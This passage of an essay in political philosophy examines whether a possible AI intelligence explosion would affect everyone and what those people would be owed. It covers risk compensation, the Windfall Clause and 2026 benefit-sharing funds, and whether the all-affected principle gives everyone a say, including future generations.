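This is reasonable for the claim he is attacking. None of the evidence so far shows that AI will keep accelerating until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments prepare, but they conclude only that a path to an explosion is coherent and consistent with the evidence. Tadepalli's 49% comes from a model that leaves out several of the obstacles, so it is not a forecast.

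The premise of Possibility requires only a real chance of a singularity-type event within the reach of present policy, which is much weaker than the claim Thorstad argues against. Thorstad says that his five reasons do not make even that stronger claim physically impossible. Someone who accepts all five can still accept the premise if they think there is a real chance of something smaller, such as a few years in which AI research runs ten times faster and the results spread around the world.

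## In what sense everyone would be affected, and what they would be owed

Even if there is a real chance of a singularity-type event, it remains to be shown whom the event would affect. The Scope premise is that it would affect everyone, which can mean four different things.

1. Exposure: every living person faces some chance of harm.
2. Change: every person's life ends up different, for better or worse.
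3. Equality: the event affects everyone to the same degree.
4. Single body: something happens to humanity as a whole, such as extinction or the permanent loss of control over its own future.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, refuse contact with outsiders. An AI disaster that killed every human would kill them too, so Exposure holds for them. But an AI boom that made the rest of the world ten times richer might not change their lives. Humanity as a whole could also lose something before anyone's daily life had changed much, by giving up control of its future through many small concessions.

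With older dangers, Exposure usually holds while Equality fails. A nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill people in the target cities within hours, and smoke from the fires could then ruin harvests in countries that took no part. Climate change reaches everyone, but low-lying island states may lose their land despite having emitted almost none of the carbon dioxide that caused it. COVID-19 disrupted life on every continent, but it killed the old at far higher rates than the young and ended sooner in countries that could buy the first vaccines. The internet has spread less completely. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) notes that two billion people still have no access to it. Some of them are still affected when a bank or government office moves its services online.

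| Event | Exposure | Change | Equality | Single body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large nuclear war | Yes | Yes, if it happens | No | If civilisation does not recover |
| Climate change | Yes | Increasingly | No | Only in extreme cases |
| Pandemic | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone | No | Only in extreme cases |
| Spread of the internet | To some indirect harms | Most people | No | No |
| Singularity-type event | Yes, if it could be catastrophic | Nearly everyone | Only in part, even in extinction | If it ends in extinction or lasting loss of control |

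Even extinction would not be perfectly equal, since a child would lose more years than a ninety-year-old.

The Scope premise requires only that, for each person, either Exposure or Change holds, so it can be true even if people are affected unequally. It is easier to defend than it looks, because a singularity-type event is worldwide by definition.

### Arguing across different values

People disagree about what the rich owe the poor, or what one country owes another, so an argument from a single theory of justice will persuade mainly those who already hold it. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) try to avoid this problem with a "vector field" approach. They assume, without arguing for it, that superintelligence might arrive this century, and ask how that prospect should change the priorities of people who start from different values.

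The method starts with the weight someone gives to economic equality as a policy goal today and works out how that weight should change under the special circumstances of a transition to superintelligence. A socialist and a libertarian start with very different weights, but if those circumstances give both of them a reason to care more about equality than they do now, both should move in the same direction. In mathematics, a vector field assigns an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are political positions and the arrows show which way each should shift.

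The method is useful only if many of the arrows point the same way. If every ideology reacted differently to superintelligence, f would be only a lookup table, as Bostrom and his co-authors acknowledge. They also exclude advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. If the circumstances gave each of two rivals a stronger reason to attack the other, "attack more" would be a shared direction but not a policy worth recommending.

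The arrows show which way someone's priorities should shift, but rarely how far. A finance minister might learn that she should care more about the world's poor, but not how much more. An arrow can also vanish, because an appeal to fairness won't move someone who gives fairness no weight at all. It therefore helps that the four circumstances the paper discusses under "allocation" (who gets what) appeal to different motives. For example, risk externalities appeal to fairness, while the veil of ignorance appeals to self-interest.

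### The girl in Azerbaijan

A risk externality is a risk that one party's activity imposes on others who neither take part nor consent. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If building superintelligence carries some risk of human extinction, she shares that risk with everyone else. They argue that fairness therefore requires giving her a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well.

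Under a proposed Risk Compensation Principle, policymakers who aim at the public good should consider arranging compensation for people put at risk by someone else's activity, based on the probable harm. This matters most where full compensation would be impossible after the harm, for instance because the victim would be dead or the culprit bankrupt. Extinction is the extreme case because nobody would be left to receive compensation or order it.

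Under the principle, policymakers need only "consider" compensation, because many useful activities impose small risks on strangers and also bring them benefits they don't pay for. A company might never develop a new medicine if it had to pay for every risk the medicine created but could not charge for all of its benefits. Bostrom and his co-authors warn that counting only the harms could produce worse incentives than counting neither harms nor benefits.

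It is less obvious that any benefit can make up for a risk of death. Suppose the girl's life without superintelligence would be worth V to her, the project has a probability p of killing her, and success would add G to the value of her life. If death counts as zero, the gamble leaves her no worse off on average when

(1 − p)(V + G) ≥ V

which means that G must be at least pV/(1 − p). With a 1% risk, success has to make her life about 1% better. With a 10% risk it has to make it 11% better, and with a 50% risk, twice as good. A decent income and modern medicine could easily clear the lowest of these bars for a poor family. Money alone might never clear the highest, because each extra dollar adds less to a life than the one before.

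Extra years of life might better compensate people for a risk to their lives. Bostrom and his co-authors think superintelligence could soon lead to medicine that frees people from ageing. But whether that prospect justifies the risk would depend on the person. A man of 85 with a failing heart might rationally accept a risk that would be far too great for the girl, who can expect decades of life anyway.

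The calculation also leaves out consent. A surgeon who operates on a patient without asking has wronged him, even if the operation was a good bet. So a fair share of the benefits could answer the girl's complaint that others gain from a risk she bears, but not her complaint that nobody asked her. The second complaint is an argument for also giving her a part in the decision.

A share that arrives only if the project succeeds is worth something beforehand to someone exposed to the risk, much as a lottery ticket is, but only if the promise is credible while she bears that risk. A company that decides to share its gains only after it has succeeded has not compensated anyone for the risk.

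### Concentration and the veil of ignorance

Superintelligence could also change who holds wealth and power. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change. Concentration makes income or influence more unequal, until in the extreme case one person, organisation or country owns everything. Permutation moves people to different places in the distribution, and in the extreme case someone's present wealth or rank would not help predict their future wealth or rank. Bostrom and colleagues argue that extreme versions are more likely during a machine intelligence revolution than in ordinary times, though they do not claim that either is likely.

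They give four mechanisms. If machines replace most labour, a larger share of income will go to the owners of capital, who are fewer than wage earners. The first group to build superintelligence might gain a lead that nobody could overcome. Rapid change might destroy the value of some people's skills and investments while making others rich. Automated policing and surveillance might allow a regime to stay in power without support from the public or even the wider elite.

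Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect growth to accelerate while labour's share of income falls, so most of the gains may go to a narrow group. They compare ways to distribute tax revenue and ways to raise it, including taxes on robots, computing power, land and wealth. They find it most promising to give everyone a share of capital or a basic income funded by taxes on capital.

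Bostrom and his co-authors also give a self-interested reason for sharing. In the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment, people choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will hold in it. People today are in a similar position, because nobody is sure who will build superintelligence, where or when. Most people would lose more from being poor than they would gain from being twice as rich, so it would be in their interest to agree now that the winners will share. The same applies to power, since most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's, not even their own.

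This argument for sharing with the whole world has weakened as the likely winners have become easier to identify. Bostrom and his co-authors already admitted that some locations were less likely to win than others. In *Silicon Valley Socialism* (October 2026), the blogger Cameron described the approach of multi-trillion-dollar share sales by OpenAI and Anthropic. Shareholders in such companies still can't be sure of winning, so they have a reason to insure one another. They have much less reason to insure a village in Azerbaijan, which is very unlikely ever to be in a position to return the favour. The risk the girl bears is a stronger basis for her claim.

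### The arithmetic of abundance

The last of the four circumstances is cornucopia, the possibility of so much new wealth that generosity costs the giver almost nothing. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a world economy so large that 5% of its output would provide every person with $40,000 a year and access to futuristic healthcare and entertainment.

The income estimate uses 2017 figures. Paying $40,000 a year to each of 7.6 billion people would cost about $304 trillion annually. For that to be 5% of world output, output would have to be about $6,080 trillion. In 2017 it was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. The economy would have to grow about 75-fold on the first measure and a little under 50-fold on the second. At market rates, the full payment would have been nearly four times world output in 2017, and 5% of that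 output would have given each person only about $530.

Growth of 50 to 75 times takes about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson, whom the paper cites, thinks the economy could double every year or even every month once machines reach human level, so six doublings would take six years or six months. The arithmetic is sound, but the $40,000 depends on the economy growing that much.

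Bostrom and his co-authors argue that, at that level of wealth, the most important thing is for others to receive more than nothing. If 0.1% of a state's output could give everyone on Earth an excellent life, then whether it gave 0.1% or nothing would matter enormously, while the choice between 1% and 10% might matter little. They call this minimal generosity epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. It might appeal even to someone who rejects large-scale redistribution today, because giving away a tiny share of output would do so much good.

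It would also leave the recipients dependent on the giver. A state that keeps 99.9% of its wealth can stop giving away the other 0.1% at any time, and if it no longer needs anyone else's labour, nobody will have much leverage to object. The paper partly addresses this by also calling for power to stay widely distributed, so that individuals keep control of their own lives, for example through inalienable rights.

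### The common good principle

In his 2014 book, Bostrom stated the common good principle that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all of humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A project that might kill everyone can meet the benefit requirement only if each person's expected gain outweighs the risk to that person. A positive average is not enough, since a huge gain for shareholders could hide a loss for someone else.

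The part about ideals leaves open who decides what they are. Human rights treaties are the obvious source, and Bostrom and colleagues cite them as evidence of worldwide agreement that individuals should have substantial rights and power. But they add that China has not ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, and the United States has not ratified the one on economic, social and cultural rights. These two countries have the strongest AI industries.

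Abundance could settle some disagreements about ideals. If one group wants nature reserves and another wants cathedrals, a rich enough world can have both. But no amount of wealth can settle a dispute in which one group wants to forbid what another wants to do. So the principle gives little guidance on what a superintelligence should aim for. It is more useful as a prohibition, because people with very different ideals can agree that nobody should build superintelligence to serve a single company, country or family.

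Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend a similar prohibition without assuming superintelligence. They argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, and they contrast two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps for difficult births and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt as an engineer at Volvo, which let other manufacturers use the design without paying royalties. The belt has saved about 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

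They give five arguments for the universal claim, each with a weakness:

- Human rights include a right to share in the benefits of science, and access to technology is often the best way to secure food, health and education. But this argument runs out once people's basic needs are met.
- Those who can do enormous good at little cost to themselves ought to do it. Building advanced AI is expensive, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh have to argue that the cost is small relative to the good it could do.
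- A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a rich country, through no fault of her own. Critics accept that this is unfair but deny that unfairness alone creates a duty for people who did not cause it.
- AI companies draw on knowledge that humanity has built up over millennia. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that people don't have to pay for benefits that simply come their way. The reply is that AI companies don't receive this knowledge passively, since they use it on an industrial scale to train commercial systems.
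- The rules of the world economy favour rich countries and are hard for anyone to escape, so those who profit from them have a duty to help put things right.

The argument from shared knowledge is the hardest to apply to everyone. It is unclear what a fisher on a remote island contributed to a language model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can trace each person's contribution, so the practical course is to include everyone. That is a good reason for a generous policy, but it doesn't show that the fisher has a claim. The argument from risk does apply to the fisher if the danger is real, though they mention it only briefly, as a further ground. The two kinds of argument are stronger together because, if AI proves safe, the claim to compensation for risk disappears but the claims based on need, luck and unfair rules remain.

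Inventors could still receive large rewards. Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh accept that some people may deserve more than others, and reject only a right to exclusive benefit. They also distinguish a claim to benefit from a right to help govern the technology.

### Unequal exposure and unequal responsibility

Talk of "humanity" can hide these differences. A few companies and governments make the decisions that create the risk, and their owners and citizens stand to gain the most. Describing the risk as a challenge that humanity faces together makes a subsistence farmer sound like a partner in developing the technology.

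The effects are also likely to be unequal between countries. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites estimates that poorer countries may be less exposed to automation at first, but also have less of the infrastructure needed to benefit from AI. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020) quotes a warning that new technologies are a "double whammy" for low-income countries, because they reduce the advantage of cheap labour while global supply chains make it harder to use what is left of that advantage to offset a technological disadvantage. A country that relies on cheap labour to escape poverty could therefore lose that route even if it automates little itself.

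This is a good objection to claims of Equality, and to anyone who says that "humanity" has chosen to run the risk, but it does not weaken the case for sharing benefits. If bearing a risk for someone else's gain creates a claim, then bearing more of the risk, or getting less of the gain, creates a stronger one. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote the philosopher John Broome, who makes the similar point that stronger claims require more satisfaction than weaker ones, but weaker ones still require some. So everyone should get a share, though not necessarily an equal one.

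Unequal responsibility affects who should pay. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree with the political theorist Iris Marion Young that everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it, and they add that the more powerful may bear more. The farmer and the chief executive both have a claim to benefit, but the chief executive's company has the main duty to meet those claims.

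### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is one of the most detailed proposals for doing this. A company that signs it makes a binding promise to donate part of its profits if they ever become enormous relative to the world economy. In his talk *The Windfall Clause*, Cullen O'Keefe, who led the project, presented it as a way to serve Bostrom's common good principle.

In the version that O’Keefe and colleagues use as an illustration, the rates work like income tax brackets.

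| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits equal to 2% of world output would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% of the rest. It would owe 0.209% of world output in total, or about a tenth of its profits. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and his colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the 20% bracket.

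They also imagine a company that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion that year. Divided among the ten billion or so people whom the United Nations expects to be alive then, that is about $50 each. The $40,000 in Bostrom's example is some 800 times as much. If the money went only to the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day at present, each would get about $600 a year. A single company's windfall could relieve a great deal of poverty, but it could not pay the world a basic income.

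A company might sign because the promise costs little in advance. If it had a 1% chance of making such profits by 2060 and then owed $488 billion a year forever, the expected cost today would be about $650 million, discounting future payments at 10% a year. That is only about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donation of 2015, adjusted for inflation. In return, the company could expect goodwill from its customers, staff and government. Signing becomes more expensive as a company grows more confident of a windfall, which is why O'Keefe and his colleagues call the project time-sensitive.

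They consider several ways a company might escape its promise. It could move profits to a subsidiary, pay them out as dividends, or sell its AI to a company that had not signed. They think careful drafting and existing law would block most of these, but they don't rule out others. They leave open how to divide the money, for instance whether by country or by person and whether poorer states should get more, but they say everyone should have some voice in how it is spent.

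Sharing the gains from AI might reduce the danger as well as compensate for it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals that deploy AI too early because the loser gets nothing. If they split the prize equally, they have no reason to rush and can wait for more safety testing. The paper suggests a windfall clause as a way to split it. But under O'Keefe's version, the winner would pay the public rather than the company that came second, and in the 2% example it would keep about nine-tenths of its profits, so the clause would do little to slow a race unless its terms were much tougher.

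### Proposals in 2026

The nearest thing to a windfall clause at a leading AI company is a fund that Anthropic announced in October. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company will commit 5% of its shares if its stockholders approve. Its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to non-profit organisations or pay "specific populations" directly, and Anthropic gives the displacement of workers by AI as an example of a problem it could address.

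Unlike the Windfall Clause, the fund does not depend on record-breaking profits. But the additional shares are optional, and Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* (2026) reports that the company has not disclosed the baseline, how it will calculate the steps, who will be eligible or when payments will start. After a tenfold rise in Anthropic's value, the board could add 10% of the shares if each step were 50% above the last, or 36% if each step were an increase of half the original baseline.

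Most other proposals are national. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% public stake in major AI companies, which would create a fund worth $7 trillion. Cameron criticises the proposal as a poor fit for Silicon Valley. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has told two ministries to study a similar idea, but Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* (2026) reports that the government has not said how it would finance the fund or who would qualify. Progress' *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* (2026) calls for a British fund and cites a King's College London poll in which only 7% of people expected the benefits of AI to be fairly shared. Elon Musk says he intends to give one SpaceX share to "every kid in America", according to Mint's *Safety net cue* (2026).

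Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be interested in such funds as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to become profitable. A government that owned half of an AI company would have a financial reason to regulate it less strictly. That would be a poor trade for the people who bear the risk, since weaker regulation could increase the danger the fund was meant to compensate them for.

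Global proposals are less advanced. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention UN Secretary-General António Guterres's call for a global AI fund, and proposals for a "Windfall Trust" that would use part of the returns from advanced AI to benefit all living people. The *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, combines redistribution with technology transfer, training and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities, because sharing the most powerful systems could itself put people at risk. For now, though, the plans with the most money behind them would mainly serve the citizens of the countries that adopt them. Neither Sanders's dividend nor Musk's share would go to the girl in Azerbaijan, though she would bear the same risk of extinction as an American child.

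## Whether everyone affected should have a say

Even if the girl in Azerbaijan received a fair share of the benefits, she could complain that nobody asked her. The usual basis for giving people like her a say is the all-affected principle, under which everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it.

A case from Botswana gives even a generous laboratory reason to consult the people whose interests it wants to look after. Fung and Gray (2024) describe it in *The All-Affected Principle*, the introduction to a collection of essays they edited. The Gates Foundation gave some $100 million to treat HIV and AIDS there, and deaths from AIDS fell. But infant and maternal mortality rose, and some critics say the foundation's higher pay had drawn doctors and nurses away from ordinary care. The people who suffered had little chance to influence the programme. The critics may be wrong about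 the cause, but people who live with a plan often know things about it that the planners don't. Two contributors to the collection, Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich, argue that the foundation would owe people a say even if it did only good, because deciding for other adults what is good for them is disrespectful.

### From Roman guardians to a worldwide vote

The principle goes back to a Roman law of 531 about children with several guardians. All the guardians had to agree before anyone could end the joint guardianship, because what touches all similarly must be approved by all. "All" meant the few people whose rights the law already recognised. Medieval lawyers applied the maxim to much larger groups and had to weaken it, since one man away on crusade could otherwise hold up a case for years. The English jurist Henry de Bracton required only that everyone concerned be summoned to a hearing,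 where they could speak but not block the decision.

The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the idea its modern form in 1970. He held that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. As Fung and Gray recount, he thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he soon listed its troubling implications. People in one city might need a vote on schools but not on zoning, and those who pay more tax might deserve more votes. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results affected them so profoundly.

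The political philosopher Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might possibly affect them. He includes possible effects because who is actually affected can depend on the result of the vote. Suppose a town votes on whether to dam a river, and villagers downstream will lose their water only if the town votes yes. If only people affected by the outcome may vote, nobody can know whether the villagers are eligible until the vote is over. Including everyone whom any of the options would affect solves this problem, but then hardly any large decision leaves anyone out.

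Lagerspetz, in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, considers Goodin's reading the only coherent one but thinks it defeats the principle's original purpose of drawing boundaries between electorates. This problem is serious in ordinary politics but matters much less for a singularity-type event, because if the Scope premise is true, even a strict version of the principle that counts only large and likely effects would include nearly everyone.

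In a later essay, *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin argues that electorates have been geographical because people who live near one another used to have the most frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain dealings with one another. Distance was only a rough guide to such dealings, and it has become a poor one now that states and companies can do so much to people far away. A laboratory's dealings with a village in Azerbaijan meet only some of Goodin's four measures, since an intelligence explosion would affect the villagers deeply and in many parts of their lives, but would be a single event and is far from certain. Goodin allows that a rare and unlikely dealing can matter more than all the routine ones, and gives the example of a patient and an oncologist.

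He also suggests that outsiders could vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them, much as federal systems already divide authority. The girl's family could then have some influence over superintelligence without voting on California's schools. This makes the Latin American friend's proposal much less absurd.

### People whom a decision binds

The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to those whom a decision binds. It is appealing because governments back laws with force and owe a special justification to the people they can punish for disobeying. It also seems likely to keep electorates close to their present size.

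Goodin argues that if being bound by a law entitles someone to a vote on it, many foreigners are entitled to one. States have long claimed the right to prosecute anyone who counterfeits their currency, wherever it happens, and many now claim the same right over foreigners who plan terrorism abroad. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) conclude that even the best version of this principle has serious difficulties. They suggest it might work best as part of the all-affected principle, since being subject to a law is one way of being affected.

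In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, the political theorist Mark Warren (2024) worries instead that the all-subjected principle leaves out too much. One country's democratic decision can feel like tyranny to people across the border, even though they don't have to obey it. Polluted air harms people without subjecting them to any orders, and so would a dangerous AI.

### Building, releasing and forbidding

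Dahl and Goodin wrote about governments, but most contributors to Fung and Gray's collection extend the all-affected principle to companies and other private bodies. Fung and Gray begin with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the upper atmosphere without asking the countries affected. Some get milder weather, others get worse storms, and one sends soldiers to stop him. A company that builds superintelligence would be in much the same position as the billionaire, and whom it would have to ask depends on which of the two principles applies.

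| Decision | Whom it would affect | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| To build superintelligence | Everyone, if it could escape control before release; otherwise mainly the builder and its rivals | The builder's own staff |
| To release it | Nearly everyone, through work, prices, medicine and security | Customers who accept the terms of use |
| To forbid it worldwide | Everyone, through dangers avoided and benefits lost | Everyone |

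Under the all-subjected principle, the girl's family and the rest of her village would have a say in whether governments impose a worldwide ban to protect her, but not in a company's decision to build a superintelligence that might kill her. A defender could answer that the principle is only meant to justify commands, and that other moral rules deal with danger. That is a fair reply, but it means the principle cannot settle who should decide about superintelligence. The all-affected principle fits the case better.

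The all-affected principle doesn't favour caution, though. A ban on superintelligence would also affect everyone, including people who would have been cured. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence would prevent a quarter of those deaths and that a ban would delay it by five years. The ban would lead to 75 million deaths that could have been prevented. If building superintelligence straight away carried a 1% risk of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 80 million. On these invented figures the two choices are close, at least if only people alive today count, and small changes to the figures could favour either one.

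Those who would lose from a ban are easy to overlook. Workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI can at least find one another, but nobody can yet identify the people who will fall ill in 2040 with something that a superintelligence could have cured by then, so those people have no organisation or spokesman.

Requiring everyone's consent would block every option for superintelligence, although one of them has to happen. If only one person in a million objected to building it, any of those 8,000 people could stop it, and at least as many would object to a ban. In most votes, a deadlock leaves things as they are, and people treat that as neutral. Here, leaving things as they are means that companies keep racing to improve AI, which imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. That option would therefore need their approval too, and it would not get it.

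In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) notes in a footnote about taxes that everyone might prefer some compulsory scheme to a voluntary one, yet there may be no single compulsory scheme that everyone prefers. The same could easily be true of AI. Every country might want some enforceable rule, yet there may be no single rule that all of them would accept.

### The rejected suitors

Nozick's main objection is that being affected by a decision does not give anyone a right to help make it. If four men propose to a woman, her answer will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. When the conductor Arturo Toscanini considered retiring, the musicians in his orchestra stood to lose well-paid work, but they had no right to a say. People who have borrowed a bus for a year don't get a vote on whether the owner may have it back, even if they have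 come to depend on it. Nozick adds that the person with the right to decide may still have a duty to consider the others, but he denies that they are owed a say, in the terms of the Claim premise.

Warren replies that the all-affected principle should cover only essential interests, which he takes to be people's ability to develop their capacities and to govern their own lives. Letting the suitors vote would override the woman's control over her own life, which the principle exists to protect. This reply works for the suitors, but its implications for Toscanini's musicians are less clear, since losing a livelihood can also damage someone's control over their life.

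The political theorist Joseph Carens (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Immigration*, points out that the woman in the example could choose only among men, because in the early 1970s other people had already decided that she could not marry a woman. People who choose whether to use an AI product today are similarly free only within limits they did not set. A worker can decline to use it, but she can't choose to live in an economy where her competitors don't use it.

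Nozick makes an exception for ways of affecting people that violate their rights, such as killing someone or chopping off an arm. A laboratory that puts translators out of work resembles Toscanini, so on Nozick's view the translators have no vote, but that comparison fails if the laboratory might kill them.

If building superintelligence would violate the girl's right not to be killed, no majority can authorise it, so the exception supports protecting her more directly than it supports giving her a vote. But the danger is only a risk, and a rule against imposing even small risks on others would forbid driving. Someone therefore has to decide how much risk is too much, and the laboratory's ownership of its computers doesn't give it the right to decide that for everyone else. The case for giving everyone affected a say is strongest here, and Nozick's examples don't address it.

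### Unequal stakes

A singularity would not affect everyone to the same degree, and it is not obvious that everyone should have the same influence. Lagerspetz notes that if people's interests give them a right to take part, it is unclear why that right should be equal. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby (2020) examine weighting votes by how much each person stands to gain or lose. Institutions already do this roughly. For example, a school's parent–teacher association is open to parents at that school and not to the whole town.

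Nobody could calculate how much weight each person should get in decisions about superintelligence without first settling how likely it is to cause extinction. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% will give the most weight to the young, and someone who thinks it is negligible will give more to the old and the sick. Whoever sets the weights would therefore largely decide the result. Equal influence is a sensible default because it doesn't require agreement on a forecast. Extinction would also come about as close as any event to meeting the Roman condition of affecting everyone similarly.

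Bargaining tends to distribute influence badly. Fung and Gray summarise an argument by the philosopher Thomas Christiano that the party with more at stake usually has less power. A poor worker needs a restaurant job more than the restaurant needs that worker, so the restaurant sets the terms. A poor country that badly needs AI medicine would negotiate with AI companies from the same weak position.

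### Whether it could work

Goodin's worldwide vote seems to require something like a world government. Even if that were possible, each person's say would be tiny. Azerbaijan has about ten million people, so it would cast roughly one vote in 800, and its villagers could lose every ballot. According to Fung and Gray, the political theorist Anna Stilz also objects that people voting on a continental or global scale might lack the information and news media needed to defend their interests. She adds that outsiders' influence can undermine a community's ability to govern itself by its own values.

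Warren accepts that a single global electorate voting on everything would be neither feasible nor desirable. He proposes separate, overlapping bodies for problems such as trade or climate change, with influence in proportion to the essential interests at stake. He also insists that voting is only one form of influence, since people can protest, argue in public, go to court or support organisations that speak for them. Fung and Gray add a weaker, passive form, in which the law obliges decision-makers to review how their plans would affect others. An AI company could review its plans' effects on people in every country without holding an election.

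His reply keeps the principle but makes it less definite. A right to influence that a protest march could satisfy is much weaker than a right to vote, and a company could hold hearings and then do what it had already planned. To be worth having, a hearing needs some consequence, such as a duty to answer objections publicly or a court that can send a decision back.

Stilz's point about self-government has less force here than for schools or taxes, because a community's right to run its own affairs does not obviously include a right to endanger everyone else. Some contributors to the collection use the all-affected principle modestly, as a warning that something may be wrong when a decision threatens people's important interests and they cannot influence it. The remedy might be a vote, a legal right or a better decision. Decisions about superintelligence would meet those conditions. This supports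 Bracton's version of the Claim premise, under which everyone has a voice but nobody has a veto, though it does not support an equal worldwide vote.

### Consent and representation

Asking all 8 billion people would be impractical, and their answers would not settle the matter. Many are children, few have had a chance to study the risks, and some are very poor. Carens discusses migrants who might give up basic rights to enter a rich country, and comments that "desperate people will agree to almost anything." A family without clean water might accept a 10% risk of extinction for a decent income, but that choice would reflect their situation more than whether the risk is acceptable.

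Philosophers often turn to hypothetical consent instead, and ask what people would agree to if they were well informed and had no unfair advantage. Rawls's veil of ignorance is one version. This approach can include everyone without a ballot. But the answer depends heavily on the imagined people's attitude to risk, which the theorist has to choose. People who maximise their average prospects would accept some risk of death for a large enough reward, while people who guard against the worst outcome would refuse even a tiny risk, whatever the reward.

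Hypothetical consent is a useful test of whether a policy is fair, but it doesn't give anyone a say. It can excuse a surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient, but not one whose patient is awake and able to answer. Some of the people a singularity would affect can answer for themselves, so hypothetical consent is not enough for them.

Representation by states is the most practical of the three, since governments already negotiate for their people, but it works badly for people whose government does not answer to them. Fung and Gray cite the political theorist Terry Macdonald, who argues that governments in places where multinational companies operate are often more beholden to the companies than to their citizens. She concludes that the communities there should take part in regulation directly. Votes are also hard to divide fairly among states. One vote per state gives Tuvalu's roughly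 ten thousand people as much weight as India's 1.4 billion, while votes based on population give small countries almost no influence.

No arrangement of this kind would make every decision acceptable. Carens distinguishes who has the right to decide from what anyone may rightly decide, and thinks some options should be ruled out however inclusive the process is. If every other state voted to test a dangerous system on one unwilling country, the test would still be wrong. So part of what the girl is owed is a limit on what others may do to her, and that limit doesn't depend on whether she is represented or her government asks for it.

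### Speaking for future generations

People not yet born can't vote, and Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that they don't need to. He holds, against most political theorists, that people alive now cannot affect those who will live several generations later, so the all affected principle does not require including them. A familiar argument that supports this view is that large decisions change who meets whom and when they have children, so a different choice today would eventually produce a different set of people. Nobody in the distant future could say the choice had made their life worse, because without it they would not have existed.

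It would be odd if the present generation could do as it liked because its choices affect who will exist later. Suppose a superintelligence helps a dictatorship stay in power for a thousand years. The dictatorship will frustrate the interests of people who had no part in the decision. It seems reasonable to call them affected, even if they owe their existence to the same events. Extinction is harder to fit under the principle that everyone affected should have a say, because it would leave no future people who had been denied one. The loss of everyone who might have lived may be a powerful reason not to take the risk, but that reason does not depend on a right to be heard.

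If future people should have a voice, someone alive has to speak for them. The old Roman law offers a model, since its guardians acted for children who could not act for themselves. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can advise and review public bodies but can't block their decisions. A similar guardian could take part in decisions about superintelligence.

A guardian for future generations would have an unusually hard job. A lawyer who represents a child can watch how the child is doing and change course, but nobody from the year 2500 can correct or dismiss the guardian. Two honest guardians might also disagree completely, with one arguing for delay because extinction would end everything, and the other for speed because each lost decade leaves later generations poorer and sicker than they might have been. Counting votes would not help, because future people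 will vastly outnumber the living if humanity survives for long, and their guardian would always outvote everyone else. It is therefore easier to defend giving the guardian a right to speak and to demand reasons than giving the guardian votes.

### What the public thinks

Most of the recent polling on the pace of AI comes from the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in October on a survey by the Associated Press-NORC Center. In the survey, 64% of US adults called AI's development "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only about half said the same of promoting innovation.

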